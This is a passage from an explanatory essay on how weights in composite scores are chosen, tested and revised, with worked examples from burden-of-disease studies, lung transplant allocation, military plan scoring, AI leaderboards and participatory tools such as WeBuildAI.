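C keeps the overall total roughly where it would be with equal weights. In the 1996 edition, C was 0.1658, and a year counted as 1.52 at age 25, where the curve peaks, and as 0.54 at age 80. One year at 25 was therefore worth 2.8 years at 80.

Murray defended the weights by arguing that young and middle-aged adults support children and the old, so their illness harms others as well. Supporters added that the weights treat everyone equally over a lifetime, because everyone passes through the same ages. Sudhir Anand and Kara Hanson objected in *Disability-Adjusted Life Years: A Critical Review* (1997) that a measure of ill health should not depend on how useful the sick person is to others. If usefulness counted, the study would also have to give more weight to other useful people, such as high earners, to be consistent, and the study ruled that out. This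 is a strong objection. The lifetime argument answers the charge of favoring some people over others, but only for people who live through all the ages.

The 2010 edition of the study, published in 2012, dropped age weights after its leaders consulted philosophers, ethicists and economists. It also stopped discounting, which had counted each future year 3 percent less than the year before. The table shows how each change affects the calculated loss from the death of one person who would otherwise have lived to 80.

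| Age at death | Age weights and discounting | Discounting only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newborn | 33.0 years | 30.3 years | 80 years |
| 25 | 32.5 years | 26.9 years | 55 years |
| 70 | 5.4 years | 8.6 years | 10 years |

Dropping age weights alone raises the calculated loss from a death at 70 by 60 percent and lowers the loss from a death at 25 by 17 percent. It also slightly lowers the loss from a newborn's death, because the old formula gave extra weight to the adult years ahead. Dropping discounting as well mostly cancels the gain for older people relative to young adults. A death at 70 counts for 17 percent as much as a death at 25 under the original rules, 32 percent without age weights, and 18 percent without age weights or discounting.

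The original study estimated 1.38 billion lost years for 1990, and the 2010 edition raised the estimate for that year to 2.50 billion. The new edition also used different data, life expectancies and severity weights, so the increase does not isolate the effect of age weights. Ending discounting probably accounts for much of the increase.

### What made revision possible

| | Published weights | Outcome data | Authority to revise | People able to complain |
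|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lung allocation | Yes | Transplants and deaths by type of patient | OPTN, with a legal duty to review | Patients, doctors and advocacy groups |
| Burden of disease | Yes | None that could settle the question | The study's leaders | Academic critics |
| Military planning software | Rarely | Some, but staffs seldom compare predicted and actual harm | Commanders and defense departments | Few of the people at risk |
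| AI safety leaderboards | Usually | Little that links scores to real harm | Each leaderboard's makers | Anyone who can rerun the figures |

Outcome data mattered in the lung case because people already agreed that type O patients should have fair access. The figures showed that the score was failing to provide it, and doctors independently reported growing queues of these patients. Data could not have shown how much a year of life at 25 should count against a year at 80. Critics changed that weight by argument, and they could do so only because Murray had published the formula and his reasons for it.

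Armed forces do have the authority to revise their weights. The Pentagon withdrew its casualty cut-off values in 2018, but it published no data showing how they had affected civilians. People who live near a target have the most at stake in the weight on noncombatant deaths, yet they have no equivalent of a patient group on a committee and usually cannot know that a score exists. Some secrecy from the public is unavoidable, since an enemy who knew the weights could exploit them by placing weapons among civilians. But this risk does not explain why an army would withhold the weights from its own inspectors or from legislators with security clearance.

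Leaderboard makers are in nearly the opposite position. They can change their formulas whenever they like, and outsiders can recalculate most of their totals and publish objections. But nobody requires the makers to respond, and they have few records of harm that they could use to check whether higher-scoring models cause less of it.

### The case for stable weights

Frequent revision makes it hard to compare scores over time. A reader who compared the two burden-of-disease totals for 1990 might think the world had become far sicker. The burden-of-disease study recalculates earlier years with each new edition to avoid this, which works as long as someone has kept the original data. In Vietnam, the old and new Hamlet Evaluation System files overlapped, so analysts could compare the two methods on the same hamlets.

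Manipulation is a more serious worry. If a staff can change the weights after seeing the plans, it can choose the winner, as with Plans A and B. Fixed weights protect against this, but they make it easier for the people being scored to game the score. For example, AI developers can train a model to do well on a test whose formula never changes.

Revising too often also makes it hard to learn whether a revision worked. At the November 2025 meeting, a federal official suggested that two months would be enough for data on a new lung policy. A representative of the national transplant registry replied that deaths on the waiting list are too rare to show a clear change in a short time. A committee member said that compliance had dipped temporarily after policy changes for every organ, so the first months of data may make a good revision look bad.

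People also make plans around existing rules. Federal regulations require OPTN to consider transition arrangements for patients who are already waiting, so that a new policy does not leave them worse off. When OPTN changed the blood type scale, it let patients with approved exceptions keep them.

These are good arguments against changing weights whenever someone dislikes a ranking, but they do not justify leaving a two-to-one ratio in place for 18 years. Before the lung policy began, OPTN had committed to monitoring transplants by blood type, so it could act on the type O figures within months without anyone suspecting it of looking for a reason to change the score.

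## How to test and open up the weights

Before people argue about whether a weight is right, they can check whether it affects the choice. Several tests can show this, and the simplest doesn't use weights.

### Listing the options worth considering

One option dominates another if it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. A program can remove every option that another dominates and list the rest. Plan A dominates Plan D, which has 40 deaths, and Plan B dominates Plan E, so Plans A, B and C remain. The list still depends on which measures the staff chose. Plan E might do the least damage to homes, and it would stay on the list if that were a measure.

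With many criteria, the list of plans that no other plan beats on every criterion is often too long to help. If the results of 40 plans on each criterion were unrelated to their results on the others, the list would include about 4 plans with two criteria, 10 with three, and nearly all 40 with twelve.

The list can also include options that a weighted sum would never choose. Suppose Plan F has an 87 percent chance of success, takes 13 hours and has five expected deaths. No plan dominates it, but no set of weights ranks it first, because A, B or C always scores higher. If the commander set a limit of five deaths and kept the original weights, however, Plan F would beat Plan B by 0.70 to 0.65. Software that shows only the top scorer under each set of weights would leave out a compromise that some commanders would prefer.

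### Break-even weights

The break-even weight is the weight at which two options score the same. To find it for harm, hold success at 0.4 and let h be the weight on harm, which leaves 0.6 − h for speed. The scores are

Plan A: 0.4 + (0.6 − h) = 1 − h

Plan B: 0.3 + 0.5(0.6 − h) + 0.75h = 0.6 + 0.25h

The plans score equally when h is 0.32, and Plan B leads above that. At that weight, speed has a weight of 0.28, so a death counts as much as (0.32/8) / (0.28/24), or about 3.4 hours of delay. The commander then only has to decide whether sparing a life is worth more than 3.4 hours of delay, instead of finding the correct weight.

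The break-even weight depends on which other weights are reduced to compensate. If speed stays at 0.4 and only the weight on success falls, the break-even weight is 0.35 and a death counts for 2.6 hours. If the weights on success and speed fall equally, the break-even weight is 0.33 and a death counts for 3 hours. An analyst who reports a break-even weight should therefore say how the other weights changed.

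### Random weights

A program can also draw thousands of sets of weights at random and count how often each option comes first. Risto Lahdelma and colleagues introduced this method, stochastic multicriteria acceptability analysis, in 1998 for decisions in which the weights are uncertain or unknown. *A fairness-aware extension of Stochastic Multicriteria Acceptability Analysis for ranking* (2026) explains that the method can also find the weights that would justify putting each option first. The table gives the results for the three plans when every set of weights is equally likely.

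| | Share of weightings that put it first | Average of those weights (success, speed, harm) | Price of one death at the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 55.0% | 0.40, 0.44, 0.16 | 1.1 hours |
| Plan B | 36.7% | 0.29, 0.22, 0.49 | 6.7 hours |
| Plan C | 8.3% | 0.08, 0.11, 0.81 | 22 hours |

Plan A scores highest under 55 percent of the possible weightings, including many that no decent commander would use because they almost ignore deaths. That figure is not the chance that Plan A is the right choice. The shares also depend on the probability distribution assumed for the weights, as *Inducing a probability distribution in Stochastic Multicriteria Acceptability Analysis* (2023) makes explicit. If the commander specifies only that harm deserves at least as much weight as success and at least as much as speed, Plan A's share falls to zero, Plan B's rises to 75 percent and Plan C's rises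 to 25 percent.

The shares also depend on the scales. If somebody adds Plan D and the software stretches the harm scale to 40 deaths, Plan A comes first in 91 percent of weightings, although Plan D never does. The price column is more useful than the shares because it shows which values would lead someone to choose each plan.

*Mitigating subjectivity and bias in AI development indices* (Campello, Pelegrina and colleagues, 2024) applies random weights to the Global AI Index, which ranks 62 countries. It then builds a new ranking from the results, so nobody has to choose a single set of weights. But somebody still has to decide how likely each set is, and treating them all as equally likely favors no criterion over another, much as equal weights do.

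Random weights are better for testing how much of a published ranking to believe. The Open LLM Leaderboard ranked language models by their average score on six tests. *BenchScope* (Sha and Zhao, 2026) found that random weights changed the top model 38 percent of the time. The model that led under equal weights ranked 441st of 4,576 on the mathematics test. Two of the six tests ranked the models almost identically (correlation 0.96), so equal weights counted much the same ability twice.

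Other rankings change less when the weights change. *BankerToolBench* (2026) uses checklists of weighted items to score AI agents on investment banking work. Its developers tried three other scales for the weights and also tripled the weights of one category at a time. GPT-5.4 always came first, and no model moved by more than one place. This was a less demanding test than drawing thousands of random sets of weights, but it covers the changes a reader is most likely to suggest.

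*Epistemic Stance Flexibility Probing* (2026), which scores how far language models change their register when prompted, sets a good example for publishing such results. It reports that the same four models lead under every scoring rule tried, but that the order within the top three is "an artefact of the weights". *aiXamine* likewise reports stable tiers and unstable top places. A leaderboard could show models as tied when their order depends on the weights.

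### Varying several choices together

A staff that tests one weight at a time can miss a reversal in the ranking. Suppose it starts from the original weights of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 and rescales them to add up to 1 after each test change. If it raises the weight on harm by half, Plan A still beats Plan B, by 0.73 to 0.66. If it halves the weight on speed instead, Plan A wins by 0.75 to 0.69. If it makes both changes, Plan B wins by 0.69 to 0.67.

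A change in weights and a change in scaling can also reverse a ranking together when neither does so alone. Moving 0.1 of weight from speed to harm leaves Plan A ahead, 0.70 to 0.68. If the loss of value instead grows with the square of the number of deaths, Plan A leads 0.80 to 0.69. With both changes, Plan B leads 0.73 to 0.70.

Testing one setting at a time misses a larger share of the possible combinations as the number of settings grows. Andrea Saltelli gives a geometric argument for this in UABDivulga's *Most published sensitivity analyses are wrong* (2016). If all the combinations form a cube with the usual settings at its center, changing one setting at a time from the center never leads outside the ball that just touches the cube's faces. That ball fills 52 percent of the cube with three settings, but only 0.25 percent with ten.

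Global sensitivity analysis changes all the settings together, many times over, and calculates how much of the variation in the result comes from each one. The effect of a setting on its own is the correlation ratio that Paruolo and colleagues used for the measures in an index. The total effect also includes everything the setting does in combination with others:

Tᵢ = E[Var(y | all settings except i)] / Var(y)

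Here y is the result, and Tᵢ is the share of its variance that remains, on average, after fixing every other setting.

Nardo and colleagues tried this on the United Nations' Technology Achievement Index for 23 countries. They varied five choices and measured how many places, on average, countries moved from the official ranking.

| Choice | Effect alone | Total effect |
|---|---|---|
| Aggregation rule (sum, product or pairwise) | 0.25 | 0.43 |
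| Which measure to leave out, if any | 0.15 | 0.44 |
| Which of 20 experts supplies the weights | 0.07 | 0.40 |
| Method of setting weights | 0.04 | 0.33 |
| Method of scaling | 0.00 | 0.01 |

The individual effects add up to about half of the variation, so the rest comes from interactions. The choice of expert has little effect on its own but a larger one when its interactions are included. The Netherlands ranked sixth on average when the analysts multiplied the measures and experts set the weights by sharing out points, but 16th when the analysts compared countries in pairs and took the weights from the analytic hierarchy process.

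The average country moved almost three places in the ranking. The ranking became much steadier when Nardo and colleagues fixed the aggregation rule as a weighted sum. They concluded that if an index's builders disagree about the rule, "there is not much hope that a robust index will emerge". A military staff should probably settle the rule first too, since five rules gave three different answers for the same plans.

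Nardo and colleagues found that scaling had a tiny effect, but that finding does not apply to the plans. They compared standard ways of scaling the same set of countries, whereas adding Plan D stretched the harm scale fivefold. The analysis covers only the alternatives that someone thought to include, so a planner who wants a score to look robust can leave out those that would change it much.

### Three ways to show the result

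The simplest way to open up the weights is to show the separate measures without a total. The OECD does this in its regular report on well-being, *How's Life?*, partly because combining the measures would require controversial choices. Readers who have to pick an option must then weigh the measures in their heads.

Those mental weights can differ from the ones people state. In *Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice* (1988), Amos Tversky, Shmuel Sattath and Paul Slovic described two road safety programs. One would leave 500 casualties a year and cost $55 million, and the other would leave 570 and cost $12 million. Among people asked to choose between them, 67 percent picked the program with fewer casualties. Others saw the same figures with one missing and filled in a value that would make the programs equally good. Only 4 percent of their answers implied that the safer program was better.

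People thus seem to give more weight to the goal that stands out as most important when they choose from separate columns than when they set a rate. A commander who reads three columns might spare more lives than one who states how many hours a life is worth. The experiment does not show which answer is the person's real view, so it would be worth asking both ways and examining any conflict.

Another design shows the total and states its exchange rates in words. If the rate between success and speed stays at its original value, the screen could show the commander that Plan A leads if a death counts for less than 3 hours of delay, Plan B if it counts for 3 to 15, and Plan C if it counts for more. It would also show the current setting, 1.5 hours. This gets harder to read with more criteria, because a score with twelve criteria has eleven separate exchange rates. Showing the current setting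 may also bias people toward it, so the software could ask for the commander's own figure first.

Software can also let users set the weights themselves. The OECD's *Better Life Index*, which opened in 2011, compares countries on 11 topics, such as health, housing and income. The OECD's *What's the Better Life Index?* answers the question "Which country is #1?" with "That's up to you!" Since a 2025 update, users have rated each topic from 0 to 10, starting from a default of 5. The site divides each rating by the sum of all the ratings, so if a user rates education 10 and leaves the other ten topics at 5, education gets a weight of 16.7 percent.

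Balestra, Boarini and Tosetto (2018), in *What matters the most to people?*, analyzed the weights that about 130,000 users had shared by the end of 2017, when the scale ran from 0 to 5. Users gave the most weight to health, followed by life satisfaction and education. Men gave more weight to income than women did, and older users gave more to health and safety than younger ones. The figures do not represent any country's population, because people chose to take part, only 41 percent of them were women, and the site could not tell whether someone had answered twice.

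As with other direct ratings of importance, the site's users also do not face trade-offs directly and may not realize that the ratings are relative, as Balestra and colleagues acknowledge. Someone who rates every topic 5 gets the same ranking as someone who rates every topic 1. The data show the weights people chose, but not whether the resulting rankings changed any decision.

Users may also pick weights that suit them. Among about 4,000 users who answered extra questions, people tended, in 9 of the 11 topics, to give more weight to the parts of life they were satisfied with. The tendency was weak, and even with age, sex, education and other traits included, the statistical models explained at most 4 percent of the variation in weights.

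People have a stronger motive to choose weights that favor them when a ranking affects their work. In aiXamine's test of random weightings, eight models each came first at least once, so the developer of any of them could choose weights that put its own model first. The best protection is to have users commit to their weights before they see the scores, and to print those weights beside any ranking they publish.

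### Giving affected people a say

When users set their own weights, each user gets a different ranking, so an organization that has to make one decision needs a way to combine the rankings. Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) built such a method, *WeBuildAI*, with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh nonprofit whose volunteers carry surplus food from shops and other donors to charities. The nonprofit's dispatchers were overworked, and 20 percent of the charities received 70 percent of the donations.

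The study started with 23 participants, who were staff, volunteers, donors and charity workers. Each compared 40 to 50 pairs of possible recipients that differed in travel time, local poverty, size and other factors, and software inferred weights from the choices. The 15 people who finished every session also wrote scoring rules by hand. When asked which version represented them better, ten picked the inferred weights.

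For every donation, each person's model ranks the charities and awards points by rank, a method called the Borda count. On average, the participants gave 46 percent of the votes to the staff, 24 percent to the charities, 19 percent to the volunteers and 11 percent to the donors. The program recommends twelve charities, shows how each group ranked them, and leaves the choice to a dispatcher.

Lee and colleagues tested the program by simulating its decisions on 1,760 past donations.

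| | Dispatchers | Program |
|---|---|---|
| Inequality between charities (Gini index, 0 = equal) | 68 | 42 |
| Share of donations going to the least-served half of charities | about 5% | about 20% |
| Median poverty rate where the food went | 18.3% | 21.6% |
| Median distance | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

The program did better than the dispatchers on both fairness and distance, so in this case there was no trade-off between them. The dispatchers had tended to pick charities they remembered from recent deliveries, and almost any systematic search might have improved on that. Because the test did not include a program with weights set by the staff alone, it can't show whether participation produced better weights.

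The evidence for participation itself comes from interviews, where people said it made the program fairer and increased their trust. The interviewees were a small group of volunteers, nearly all white, and the researchers paid them for their time. The people who eat the food took no part. The nonprofit had no contact details for them, and charity workers spoke on their behalf.

The way people were asked for their priorities also affected the results. One staff member's handwritten rule favored poor neighborhoods, but her answers to the paired comparisons favored short trips. She chose the version based on the comparisons because it was closer to how she worked. One volunteer trusted the organization less after seeing that its staff gave little weight to poverty and access to food, although she still called the program fair.

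Voting among models also requires deciding how many votes each group gets, and that choice can determine the result, just as the weights can in a weighted sum. Suppose the staff's models rank three military plans A, B, C and everyone else's rank them C, B, A, with two points for first place and one for second. Plan A wins if the staff have more than half of the votes, and Plan C wins if they have less than half. Plan B never wins outright, even though no model ranks it last.

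*A Theoretical Framework for Adaptive Utility-Weighted Benchmarking* (Waggoner, 2026) proposes deriving the weights for AI leaderboards from choice experiments. Developers, users and other groups would choose between hypothetical AI systems that differ in qualities such as accuracy, speed and clarity. A formula would turn each group's choices into weights, multiply them by the group's importance and add the results together. The weights would then change gradually as people gave more feedback. The proposal is only theoretical so far, with no participants, data or test on a real leaderboard.

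The proposal leaves large judgments open. Somebody must decide how much each group counts, perhaps by its size or authority, and choose the formula that turns preferences into weights. Waggoner lists three possible formulas. If a group's preference scores for two measures are 1 and 2, the second measure's weight is 2 times the first's under one formula, 2.7 times under another and 1.2 times under the third. The last two formulas also break one of the paper's own conditions, that multiplying all of a group's scores by the same number should not change the relative weights.

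An army cannot hold a workshop with the people who live near a target, but it could, without revealing any plan, ask aid workers or survivors of air attacks how they would weigh delay against deaths. They would be stand-ins, as the charity workers were in Pittsburgh, and might judge differently from the people at risk.

People may still disagree after any of these procedures, but their disagreement does not always affect the decision. Three officers who think a death should count for 4, 8 and 14 hours of delay would all choose Plan B if success and speed were traded at the original rate. If their values were further apart, such as 2 hours and 20, they would not all choose the same plan, and the commander would have to choose a rate and take responsibility for it.
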